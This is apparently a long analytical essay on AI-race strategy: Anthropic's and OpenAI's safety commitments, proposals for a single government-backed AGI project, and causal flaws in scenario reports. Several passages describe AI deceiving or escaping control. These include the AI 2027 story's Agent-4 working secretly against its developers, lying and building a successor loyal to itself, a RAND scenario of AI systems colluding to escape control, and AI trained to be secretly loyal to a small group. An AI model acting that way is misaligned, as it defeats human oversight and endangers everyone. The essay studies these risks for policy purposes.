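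The change to the policy was smaller than the headlines suggested, but it still matters because the reason for not pausing is the same displacement claim that Anthropic uses to justify being at the frontier. That claim may well be correct, but any company that considers itself slightly more careful than the next can use it, at any level of risk. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. If each company continues because the others would, the argument explains what all of them do, so it cannot show that any one of them is better.

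Anthropic says a later update makes explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But a freedom to pause is less useful to outsiders than a duty to pause, because they cannot base plans on it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that walking back a promise has a downside even when there were strong reasons to do it.

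The new policy offers some evidence about what helping Anthropic would do. According to Williams and Freund, the company used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and will adopt stronger ones if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. If Anthropic follows this policy, help that gave it a clear lead would make it more careful, but help that only brought it level with a rival would not.

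### Whether rivals follow

Anthropic's best evidence that it influences others is its Responsible Scaling Policy. It was the first company to publish such a safety framework, and it reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so since. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish such frameworks.

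The other companies' frameworks came later, but that does not prove that Anthropic caused them. The nonprofit METR helped to develop the idea in 2023 and was promoting it, so some companies might have adopted frameworks without Anthropic's example. Williams and Freund's statement that many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's is better evidence, since a common cause such as METR's promotion would not by itself make the documents resemble one company's version. Even so, Anthropic's effect could range from bringing the frameworks forward by a few months to being responsible for most of their content.

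Anthropic says that its framework made it build stronger safeguards, and that some other companies introduced similar filters against biological weapons. It had also hoped that models reaching the thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but this mostly did not happen.

Amodei also describes influence through hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may cite a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits. The only evidence for the size of the effect is Amodei's impression. Researchers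 could test it with rival companies' records, if those companies recorded why candidates turned them down and when their own policies changed.

A company with this much influence can also make things worse. Companies that copied Anthropic's pledge may copy its withdrawal, and Williams and Freund fear that some will do so without adopting the regular risk reports and public safety goals that Anthropic introduced alongside it. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards if the cost was similar. Rivals can therefore influence Anthropic too, so a careful company other than Anthropic could improve the industry without leading it.

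### Whether another company speeds up the race

Critics object that Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes everyone go faster. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left the company in September 2026, said that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). He did not think Anthropic was cutting corners at the time, but according to eWeek, he feared that even a safety-conscious company could eventually accept greater risks rather than fall behind. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set an example, which leads its rivals both to race and to follow the example. He considers this a poor trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate.

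Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but he writes that his strategy works better for the leading company, which can do more to raise other companies' standards. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has several times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He rejects stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

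Yet he says in a footnote that the strategy works to some extent from behind, only less powerfully. That leaves open how much a lead adds to the company's good influence and how much it speeds up the race. A company in close second might keep most of the influence while accelerating the race less. Nobody has measured either effect, and the race models give different results on whether an extra competitor makes the others more reckless.

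The phrase "coming regardless" also leaves open when powerful AI would arrive. Even if it is certain to arrive without Anthropic, it could arrive a year later than it would with Anthropic. Amodei himself argues in his September essay that slowing down by even a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make the models safer.

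Amodei has a partial answer to this. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. If so, a company that only sped up the early years did little harm, since it also brought forward the models worth studying. The harm comes from shortening the time between those models and the critical ones. That period is now under way, and Amodei says that AI's growing ability to build its successors, at Anthropic among other companies, has made progress drastically faster since the summer of 2026. Anthropic's effect on speed therefore matters more now than when the company was founded.

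The company has responded by calling for limits on everyone. In June its co-founder Jack Clark compared AI development to a car with a gas pedal and no brake, and the company said the world should have the option to slow or pause, according to Quartz (2026). In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, whatever its rivals did. He has since proposed laws that would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Karpf agrees that a commercial race to the bottom is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly when the company proposing the rules is ahead and preparing to go public. Binding rules would answer much of that objection. Which company leads would also matter less, because rivals would have to take precautions too.

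### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI addressed the problem more directly in its 2018 charter. It said it was worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

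Such a promise could widen a careful leader's margin without making the leader go faster, and could make the leader less afraid of being overtaken. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a company that sincerely made this promise would have very low enmity.

OpenAI's charter contains an early version of Anthropic's frontier argument. OpenAI said that it had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. Two companies can both believe this and race each other, each regarding itself as the safety-focused one. OpenAI's promise to step aside for a competitor was supposed to prevent that, but it depended on OpenAI judging that the competitor was sufficiently careful and close to success, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements.

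When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the California Attorney General (2025) that its new for-profit company would publish the charter. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, therefore listed the charter's stop-and-assist commitment as one that had survived. In April 2026 OpenAI issued new principles that omitted the commitment, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. The old charter was still on OpenAI's website in August, but a duty to publish the commitment is much weaker than a duty to keep it. A safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI today would be unwise to count on OpenAI's help.

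## The proposal for a single government-backed project

OpenAI's promise depended on a company choosing to stop competing. A government could take that choice away by merging the West's developers of advanced AI into one project, or by shutting down all but one of them.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress on the security implications of trade with China, is often cited as wanting something like a single government-backed project. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

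The measures the commission listed are milder than the single state project that the name suggests. The executive branch would get the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defense secretary would also give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which marks them as a national priority. Companies could keep competing under such contracts, so an argument about the effects of a merger may not apply to the commission's proposal.

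Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants state control to take a dangerous technology away from oligarchs rather than to beat China. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar ask what would happen if Western AGI development were centralised. They call the paper a rough research note. They define centralising as either merging all the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader, and they use "Western" to mean roughly American. The two methods could have different effects, since a merger pools researchers and computers while a shutdown might scatter them. Most of the analysis assumes that they are pooled.

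### Racing at home and racing with China

A single project would have no Western rival to beat. Davidson and Hadshar expect only a modest benefit from this, because teams inside the project could still race each other and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, for instance when companies scrutinise each other's systems or publish safety research to look responsible, and a merger would remove those incentives.

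The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling computing power might speed up American development at first, but the longer lead could let the United States slow down later. In an invented example, American companies would build human-level AI in 24 months and China in 30, so the United States could pause for up to six months before China caught up. If a merger brought the American date forward to month 20, the pause could last up to ten months. It would fall between human-level and superintelligent AI, when Davidson and Hadshar think safety work is particularly valuable.

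But China might merge its own projects in response. If that also saved China four months, the American lead would return to six months, and everyone would have four months less to prepare. The lead would shrink if China were better at centralising. China might also try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Even with a bigger lead, pausing an American project founded to beat China might be politically hard.

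In a comment on the LessWrong version of the note, one reader discussed this prediction about China and suggested comparing a merged project with separate companies at the same level of capability rather than at the same date. The reader argued that the incentive to steal the models would then be the same, and that the merged project would guard them better. This comparison holds a mediator fixed, because a merger would also change capability.

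One of the authors replied that China would try harder even at the same level of capability, because it would take the merger as a sign that the United States thought AGI mattered more than anything else and intended to dominate. If so, part of the merger's effect comes from what China infers from it, which depends on why the United States merged its projects. The reader pointed out that the motive could be safety, but the author thought a wish to beat China was much more likely.

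### Whether one project is easier to protect

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and could probably draw on the government's best protection, but it would also be a more attractive target. Davidson and Hadshar therefore can't say whether merging projects would make theft by China less likely. They think it would probably make theft by weaker groups less likely, because those groups could not keep up with the better defences.

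Another reader illustrated the case for merging with made-up probabilities. In the example, spies have a 50% chance of stealing the models of a single project. If there are three companies instead, the spies must divide their effort and have a 33% chance of stealing from each. Their chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. The three companies would be as safe as the single project only if the spies' chance with each company fell to about 21%.

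That calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that all three companies' models are equally valuable. It also takes the chance of theft from a single project as given, although a merger might provoke a larger attack. One of the authors replied that what matters is whether security is good enough, and expected the government to be able to protect two to five projects to the second-highest of RAND's five security levels, and perhaps to the highest.

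### Who would control it

Davidson and Hadshar are most worried that a merged project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any one company has now, and no Western competitor would have the expertise and the incentive to expose its misconduct. It would be under less pressure to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, partly because one president would otherwise have to deal with several projects.

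These changes could make a coup easier. A small group might train the project's AI to be secretly loyal to the group, and few outside experts would be able to notice. At the extreme, the group could seize permanent control.

A well-designed project could reduce the danger, for example by doing only the initial training and safety testing while several private companies adapted its models and sold access to them. But a government that set these limits could later remove them. Competition between separate companies is a more dependable check, because they have to compete to survive.

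Davidson and Hadshar tentatively conclude that centralising AI development would be bad overall because it would concentrate power. They doubt the benefits would make up for this, since China would probably speed up, and the government could regulate and protect several companies instead. But their firmest conclusion is that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. They also think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

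Their verdict depends partly on how likely AI takeover is. They put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%. One reader objected that concentrated human power matters only if humans stay in control. The authors answered that even someone with a much higher estimate should hesitate, because provoking China could make a takeover more likely.

### Slower progress and more draws from the urn

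One reader thought the note had missed the most important consideration, that centralising would probably slow progress massively. Another credited this argument to John Wentworth. The Manhattan Project didn't replace a competitive industry, since hardly anyone in the West was working on an atomic bomb before it began, so it is a weak counterexample. Nuclear fusion may be a better comparison. Many groups worked on it in the 1960s, but according to the argument, funding then became concentrated on one design, the tokamak, and progress became very slow.

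A sceptic replied that fusion probably centralised because it was hard, in which case its difficulty could also explain the slow progress. Another participant estimated that about half of today's fusion companies use other designs from the 1960s, which is some evidence that the field neglected alternatives. Neither side could say how fast fusion would have advanced with several well-funded designs.

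Slower progress would allow more time for safety research, but it could also shrink the United States' lead over China. In the earlier example, a merger that delayed the United States by four months would cut its lead from six months to two. One author also disliked slowing down through bureaucracy, because it would make the safety work less competent too.

A reader raised a different objection, comparing building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are misaligned systems. More projects mean more draws. If each draw has an independent 5% chance of producing a misaligned system, the chance of at least one is 5% with one project, 14% with three and 26% with six. The reader thinks one bad draw could be enough for catastrophe, because destroying or extorting people is easier than protecting them.

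One author answered that one good project might save the rest by sharing a method for aligning AI, or by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AI seek power. Suppose each project has a 40% chance of solving alignment, again independently. With five projects, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds, but only a 1% chance that all five do. Whether five projects are better than one therefore depends on whether one success is enough or every project must succeed.

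The author expected one success to be enough for the next few years, but thought this might reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. The other reader doubted that companies would share valuable secrets, and later pointed out that customers, including the reader, had switched to more capable models that blatantly lied. The author agreed that this was some evidence against relying on the market. After other conversations about racing, the author still preferred two projects to one, but also preferred two to six.

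### What would have to happen first

These arguments concern what a merger would cause. A merger would also be evidence about the conditions that led to it, because a government probably wouldn't take over several rich companies without a strong reason. The reason might be an AI disaster, a war scare or progress fast enough to frighten officials. Any of these could lead to a bad outcome even if the merger helped.

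Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 800 calm worlds and 200 alarming ones. The government merges the projects in 5% of the calm worlds and 60% of the alarming ones. In a calm world, merging lowers the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 75%. In an alarming world, it raises the chance from 40% to 50%.

| | Projects merge | Projects stay separate |
|---|---|---|
| Calm (800 worlds) | 40 worlds, 30 good | 760 worlds, 608 good |
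| Alarming (200 worlds) | 120 worlds, 60 good | 80 worlds, 32 good |
| All worlds | 160 worlds, 90 good | 840 worlds, 640 good |

The mergers did more good than harm, even though the outcome is good in only 56% of the worlds with a merger, compared with 76% of those without one. Of the 160 worlds with a merger, 90 went well, and only 80 would have gone well if the projects had stayed separate.

Merging in every world would still be a mistake, because it would produce 700 good outcomes, while never merging would produce 720 and merging only after an alarm would produce 740. A government considering a merger therefore needs to know the effect of merging in the kind of world it is in, and it cannot learn this from the 20-point gap or the average effect.

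The example assumes that a merger is more useful after an alarm. One argument for this is that if something had already frightened Beijing, it would learn less from an American merger, and the speed-up that Davidson and Hadshar fear might already be under way. The commission's programme, which Congress was supposed to start without waiting for a crisis, would be more provocative in this respect. But officials acting in a crisis would have less time to design limits on the project's power.

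The government's competence could also confound the comparison. Davidson and Hadshar note that a good merged project and good regulation of separate companies both depend on a competent government. If incompetent governments are more likely to merge companies because they can't regulate them, merged projects will tend to go badly partly because of that incompetence.

### Two interventions in 2026

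The United States has not merged its AI companies, but its interventions in 2026 offer some evidence of what makes it act. On 12 June, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to that model and to Mythos 5. Anthropic understood that officials suspected people could bypass the safeguard against using Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities (AsiaOne, 2026, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*). To comply, it disabled both models for all customers. The Commerce Department ended the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began returning the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

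The other intervention concerned encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration then asked the laboratories to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the agency also wanted any further research limited to a small team that coordinated with it. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) describes how the NSA has since disputed reports that it requested a pause.

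If VandeHei's account is right, both interventions followed signs of dangerous capability, as the alarm theory predicts. If criminals break some widely used encryption next year, the pause could look harmful because of confounding by indication, just as a drug can look harmful because doctors give it to the sickest patients.

The June order may have had another cause. Anthropic had already quarrelled with the government over military uses of its models, and it said that rivals' models could also find minor bugs. If they could, the danger alone doesn't explain why the government acted against Anthropic. Comparing Anthropic's later record with those of companies the government left alone would then mix the effects of the order with the effects of the quarrel.

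Neither intervention combined the companies into a single organisation. This fits Davidson and Hadshar's argument against people who think centralisation is inevitable and want to start early on a good version of it. They argue that governments can control companies through contracts and partnerships, and that the rising cost of training need not leave only one developer. For example, if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs.

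A reader of their note had predicted that the government would take control without centralising, perhaps by having an official visit and informally ask for updates. VandeHei describes something close to this, reporting that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

The secrecy means that outsiders mostly hear about dramatic interventions, so government action may look more closely tied to alarms than it is. The two cases also provide little evidence about what the government would do after a catastrophe, when a merger might become politically possible.

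### If the first developer might govern the world

Forethought has also published an argument for government control that applies if the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government (*AGI and World Government*, 2026).

The argument assumes that developers can align AI. The first project would then have to decide whose instructions its systems follow, and by default its governing board would have the final say. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence (an intelligence explosion), the project might automate almost the entire economy, disarm other military powers and stop anyone else from building a rival, which would leave whoever controlled the project to decide what happened next.

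A company's governance is poorly suited to that much power. The chief executive might outwit or ignore the board, and even if the board kept control, power would belong mainly to the largest shareholders. Forethought therefore favours a project led by governments. It wants several democracies to share control, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. The arrangement would be temporary, because people could design a better one later with AI's help. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so that none could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens.

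The authors say they are not making an all-things-considered case. As an invented example, suppose government leadership raises the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points if there is a large intelligence explosion and lowers it by 2 if there isn't. Government leadership is then worth choosing only if the chance of such an explosion is above one in six. Two people could therefore agree about what a government project would do in either case and still disagree about whether to create one, because they disagree about how likely an explosion is.

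Whether the first developer becomes a world government depends partly on who the developer is, though how fast AI can improve itself may not. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become one, because its own government has far more hard power and could step in. A government project would face no such check at home, although other countries might threaten it. Choosing a government project could therefore make the feared outcome more likely as well as less harmful. Forethought answers that if a company came close to AGI, its government would probably intervene anyway, hastily and without involving other countries.

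Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sets out a detailed design, modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation for satellite communications. Nine countries would found the project, and members would ban frontier training runs outside it. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide routine matters alone, but major decisions would need a two-thirds majority. Most of the expected benefit comes from giving one project a monopoly, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments, while preventing any single country from controlling superintelligence.

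The author thinks such a project is more likely if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion, because they would then give up much more to reach an agreement. A signed treaty would therefore be some evidence that an explosion was close, or at least that well-informed people thought so.

The author's support for the project has weakened since the first draft. A footnote explains that the author now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. The author is more confident that somebody should work out the best design in advance, in case an event suddenly changes political opinion. The preparation would be most useful then, because governments might otherwise have to improvise.

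## Scenario reports that compare futures with different leaders

Researchers often prepare for crises that haven't happened by writing scenarios, which are detailed stories about how the future might go. Several recent reports compare scenarios in which different countries lead AI or the leader behaves differently. A reader could easily assume that the difference between two of these futures is the effect of changing the leader.

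The difference between two scenarios' endings can rarely be attributed to the leader alone, because each scenario also depends on assumptions about how much powerful AI costs to build, whether anyone can control it, whether it helps attackers more than defenders and how rival governments react. If two scenarios differ on all of these, the difference between their endings is the combined effect of all the changes. Completely separating the effects of four yes-or-no assumptions would take 16 scenarios, and most reports contain far fewer. The dimensions used to compare scenarios can also be vague. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, arranges five scenarios by the speed of AI progress and the concentration of development, but admits that these dimensions are "not precisely defined".

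### RAND's eight scenarios

In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) call the degree of centralisation in AGI development "a crucial determinant" of geopolitical outcomes and offer eight scenarios to demonstrate this. Several actors race closely in four of them, and a single actor leads in the other four. Each group has one scenario in which AGI makes the United States more powerful, one in which it strengthens America's adversaries, one in which it weakens both, and one in which development halts.

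| Scenario | Developers | Result | What else the authors assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several | United States gains | AI favours neither attack nor defence; allies help to restrict chips; developers make AGI reliable |
| Cold War 2 | Several | Adversaries gain | AGI stays expensive, so only the United States and China can compete; they barely cooperate on safety |
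| The Wild Frontier | Several | Both lose | AGI is cheap and easy to copy; export controls fail; many users ignore safety |
| The Corked Bottle | Several | Development halts | An early accident leads to a treaty; AGI stays expensive; both powers quietly evade the treaty |
| The New '90s | One | United States gains | AI favours attack; the government takes control; America barely needs its allies' supplies; alignment succeeds |
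| Authoritarian Advantage | One | China gains | AGI suits authoritarian government; China's robotics investments pay off; America suffers unemployment and unrest |
| The AGI Coup | One | Both lose | Alignment fails; AI systems collude and escape control |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | One | Development halts | China fears permanent decline and risks war |

The layout alone prevents these scenarios from demonstrating the claim. Each of the four results appears once with several developers and once with one, so no result is more common with either number of developers. That balance was chosen when the table was drawn up. Similarly, if a doctor described one patient who recovered and one who died from each of two wards, those four patients could not show which ward was better.

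Within each group, the last column does most of the work. The New '90s and The AGI Coup are both supposed to be centralised, and they end differently mainly because developers can control AGI in one and not in the other. (The AGI Coup is an odd example of centralisation anyway, since it has several companies racing each other.)

Pavel and colleagues could reply that centralisation affects the kind of victory, even if it doesn't determine the winner. In The New '90s the United States dominates alone, whereas in the coalition scenario it shares its advantage with allies. But AI also favours attackers in The New '90s, which is why the government takes control. This assumption looks like a confounder, because AI that favours attackers would probably make the world more dangerous however many developers there were. The cost of AGI is probably another confounder, because a high cost limits the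 number of developers and also keeps the technology away from terrorists and criminals.

The authors acknowledge that their two axes are "not fully independent" and say they chose the scenarios for their potential impact rather than their probability. Their better evidence for the importance of centralisation comes from 26 interviews, in which people regularly named it as an important influence. That is expert opinion about a cause, mostly from AI specialists. It may be right, but the scenarios only illustrate it and add no evidence for it.

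The most obvious scenarios for comparing an American lead with a Chinese one are probably The New '90s and Authoritarian Advantage. The Chinese scenario assumes that AGI solves some of the traditional problems of dictatorship, for instance by giving rulers honest advice that their subordinates are afraid to give. The American scenario does not need this assumption. No scenario shows China dominating without AGI giving autocracies a special advantage, or America dominating despite such an advantage. The kind of lead also differs, since American developers are more than a year ahead in creating AGI, while China leads in selling AI and putting it to use.

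Another limit is that the scenarios track whether a country "gains", meaning that its power rises relative to other countries, which is narrower than whether the future is good. A strong connection between leading in AI and gaining in this sense would therefore be unsurprising. Even that connection is partly assumed, because Pavel and colleagues say it is unclear whether a country that quickly copies the leader would do just as well.

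The report ends by recommending investment in American leadership because it is a foundation of several favourable scenarios. The investment could still be wise, but this is a poor reason to make it because it considers only the favourable scenarios. American leadership also appears in a bad one, Mushroom Cloud Computing, where America's growing lead frightens China into escalating.

### Eight worlds and the policies that suit them

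*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a grid differently. The *Foreign Affairs* essay is by Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who has built AI systems for the government. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or hit a plateau, whether catching up with a breakthrough will be easy or hard, and whether China is racing for the frontier or planning to imitate later. Two answers to each question make eight possible worlds, and Sullivan and Feldman consider which American policies would suit each one.

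| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | China racing? | Policies that suit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Consider a new Manhattan Project; tighten export controls as far as enforcement allows; seek mutual restraint |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Guard the frontier; slow down when safety requires it; share AI selectively with allies |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Keep racing, but strengthen defences against attacks that use AI |
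| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Consider holding back, or use a brief lead to build defences |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Fund research and industry for the long term; spread American systems early |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | Concentrate on safety and on sharing the gains |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Make the spread of American AI central to foreign policy; consider open models |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the world's default; expect open models to dominate |

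This grid is better than RAND's for comparing policies because the outcome isn't one of its axes. Some pairs of worlds also differ in only one answer. In World 1, a single national project might be worth considering, partly for its security. World 3 is the same except that catching up is easy. There, Sullivan and Feldman see little security value in a national champion, since rivals would soon copy whatever it built. The argument for the project therefore depends heavily on how hard AI is to copy.

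But a single answer can contain several assumptions. Catching up might be easy because spies steal models, because developers train on a rival's outputs, or because China has built good chips of its own. Sullivan and Feldman say that chip controls would be essentially useless in the last case but could still delay China in the others. A planner who knew only that catching up was easy would not know whether to keep the controls.

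The paper also concedes that American policy can influence which world arises, at least on the margins. Export controls can make catching up harder. China's decision to race depends partly on how fast it thinks AI is progressing, and the paper predicts that China would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. How hard it is to catch up and whether China races are therefore partly mediators of American policy's effects. Whether superintelligence is possible at all comes closest to being a world type, because no policy can change it.

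A policy can therefore be the best choice in every world and still be a mistake. Suppose the United States must choose between a crash programme and a steady one, and each outcome has an invented score out of 100 for how good it is.

| Programme | Score if China doesn't race | Score if China races | Chance that China races | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 80 | 50 | 70% | 59 |
| Steady | 75 | 40 | 20% | 68 |

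The crash programme scores higher whether or not China races, but the steady programme is better on average because it makes a Chinese race much less likely. Someone who compared the programmes separately in each case would therefore choose the wrong one. This method would give the right answer if a Chinese race were equally likely under both programmes.

Sullivan and Feldman advise policymakers to choose the world they think most likely, test each proposal against it, and then hedge against the most dangerous worlds. Their advice should also include asking whether the proposal makes some of the worlds more likely.

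### One past and two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story with two endings. A fictional American company called OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent, when its researchers find signs that their best system, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. The evidence leaks, the public is furious, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

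In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests, and governments come to depend on it. In 2030, that system's own successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing, OpenBrain builds safer systems, and humans, mainly the committee members, stay in control.

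A fork like this is much closer to an intervention than RAND's grid is. Up to the vote, both endings have the same technology, the same misaligned AI, the same rival two months behind and the same frightened White House. Only the decision differs, and the consequences follow from it, which is roughly what Pearl's do-operation requires. The close vote also helps. Two members changing sides would reverse the result, so knowing how the committee voted would tell an observer little about the circumstances that led to the vote. If the committee had voted 10–0 in opposite directions in the two endings, it would be harder to believe that they shared the same past.

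The slowdown vote causes much of what changes after it. OpenBrain cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory and brings in several dozen outside researchers, who catch Agent-4 lying. The company shuts it down and builds a replacement whose reasoning humans can read. The replacement speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with Agent-4's 70-fold, and OpenBrain loses its lead.

It recovers because of a separate decision by the president, who shuts down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. The slowdown makes this consolidation more urgent, but a president could also have ordered it after a vote to race. The good ending therefore results from both slowing down and consolidating, and neither ending shows what slowing down alone would have achieved.

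OpenBrain also needs its safety research to succeed quickly. By January 2028, about three months after the vote, it has a training method that gives its AI the intended goals. In the same ending, DeepCent chooses a method that convinces everyone present, but its AI turns out misaligned. OpenBrain's larger number of experts and a system it can inspect partly explain its success, but the same vote could easily have led to a method that failed.

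The two endings of AI 2027, which branch at a vote, follow different rules. According to a note on its website, the race ending follows what seemed most plausible to the authors. They then returned to the branching point and wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control. Choosing the second story by its outcome creates a selection effect, because the race ending forecasts what follows one vote and is compared with a forecast of what follows the other vote if things go well.

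Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the second ending was partly an attempt to show what success might look like, and he agreed that it needs luck in several places. The team had tried for a while to write a good ending in which a pause of two or three months was too short to solve alignment, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic. That failure may be more informative than the published ending, since it suggests that a short slowdown often wouldn't be enough.

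As an invented example, suppose humans keep control 10% of the time after a vote to race and 35% of the time after a vote to slow down. Slowing down would then improve the odds by 25 percentage points, an excellent reason to do it. But a reader who saw only two endings, a disaster after racing and a success after slowing down, might think that slowing down almost guarantees survival. A third ending, in which the committee slows down and loses control anyway, would correct that impression.

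AI 2027 favors slowing down at the fork, but it warns that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation and rejects many of the decisions in it. The fork is about how a company with a two-month lead should use it, and does not compare an American leader with a Chinese one.

### When bundled assumptions help

Bundled assumptions can help a forecaster, who wants to know what else is likely to be true if a particular actor leads. If governments tend to take over AI development when AI favours attackers, news of a takeover is a reason to strengthen hospitals' computer security, even if the takeover causes no attacks.

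Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to watch for signs of which world we are in, including how fast the frontier is moving, how quickly others replicate new capabilities and how Chinese investment shifts. Planners using RAND's assumption-based planning likewise look for signposts that an assumption is about to fail. The Council on Foreign Relations has asked foreign-policy experts to predict how AI capabilities and governance will develop. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, plots their answers on a grid of four worlds. Such a survey can show which world experts expect, but not what would move us from one world to another.

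Scenarios are also useful for rehearsal. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants respond to an AI crisis in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. It doesn't matter much if the details are improbable. Lifland pointed out that a story made only of likely events would include too few extraordinary ones. In his example, some extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, so in any given month it probably won't happen. Over three years, though, the chance of at least one such event is about 67%. A government that had rehearsed only for months without one would probably be unprepared.

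Comparing possible worlds can also show how much a policy's value depends on which one comes about. Sullivan and Feldman think computing power, energy, talent and basic research would matter in most of their worlds. The value of export controls varies more. They are most valuable where catching up is hard, and in World 7 they might even hinder the spread of American systems. Someone unsure which world is coming should prefer policies that are easy to reverse. Comparing worlds can also clarify arguments, since two people who disagree about export controls may disagree only about how easy AI is to copy.

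### A cleaner comparison

A scenario report can estimate what a policy would do by comparing two stories that start from the same facts. These are facts the policy can't change, such as how hard alignment is and how far ahead the leader is today. One story then changes a single policy on a particular date, and the report traces what follows, including how rivals respond and whether the policy itself makes catching up easier or harder. The ending comes from this reasoning and isn't chosen in advance. The report then repeats the comparison with other sets of facts and weights the results by how likely each set seemed before the policy change.

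The following example draws on two of RAND's scenarios. In The New '90s, chip controls may be part of what keeps China behind, and AGI is hard for others to reproduce. In The Wild Frontier, chip controls fail and AGI is cheap. Suppose the chances of a good outcome are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | With chip controls | Without chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| AGI stays expensive | 60% | 45% |
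| AGI becomes cheap | 32% | 30% |

In the table, the controls make a difference of 15 points if AGI stays expensive and 2 if it becomes cheap, or about 11 on average if there is a 70% chance that it stays expensive. A report that compared only expensive AGI with controls and cheap AGI without them would show a gap of 30 points, most of it due to the cost of AGI. The table assumes that the controls don't affect this cost. If they pushed Chinese researchers to find cheaper methods, as Graylin believes they do, the cost would partly mediate the controls' effect, and the chance of cheap AGI would have to be higher in the scenarios with controls.

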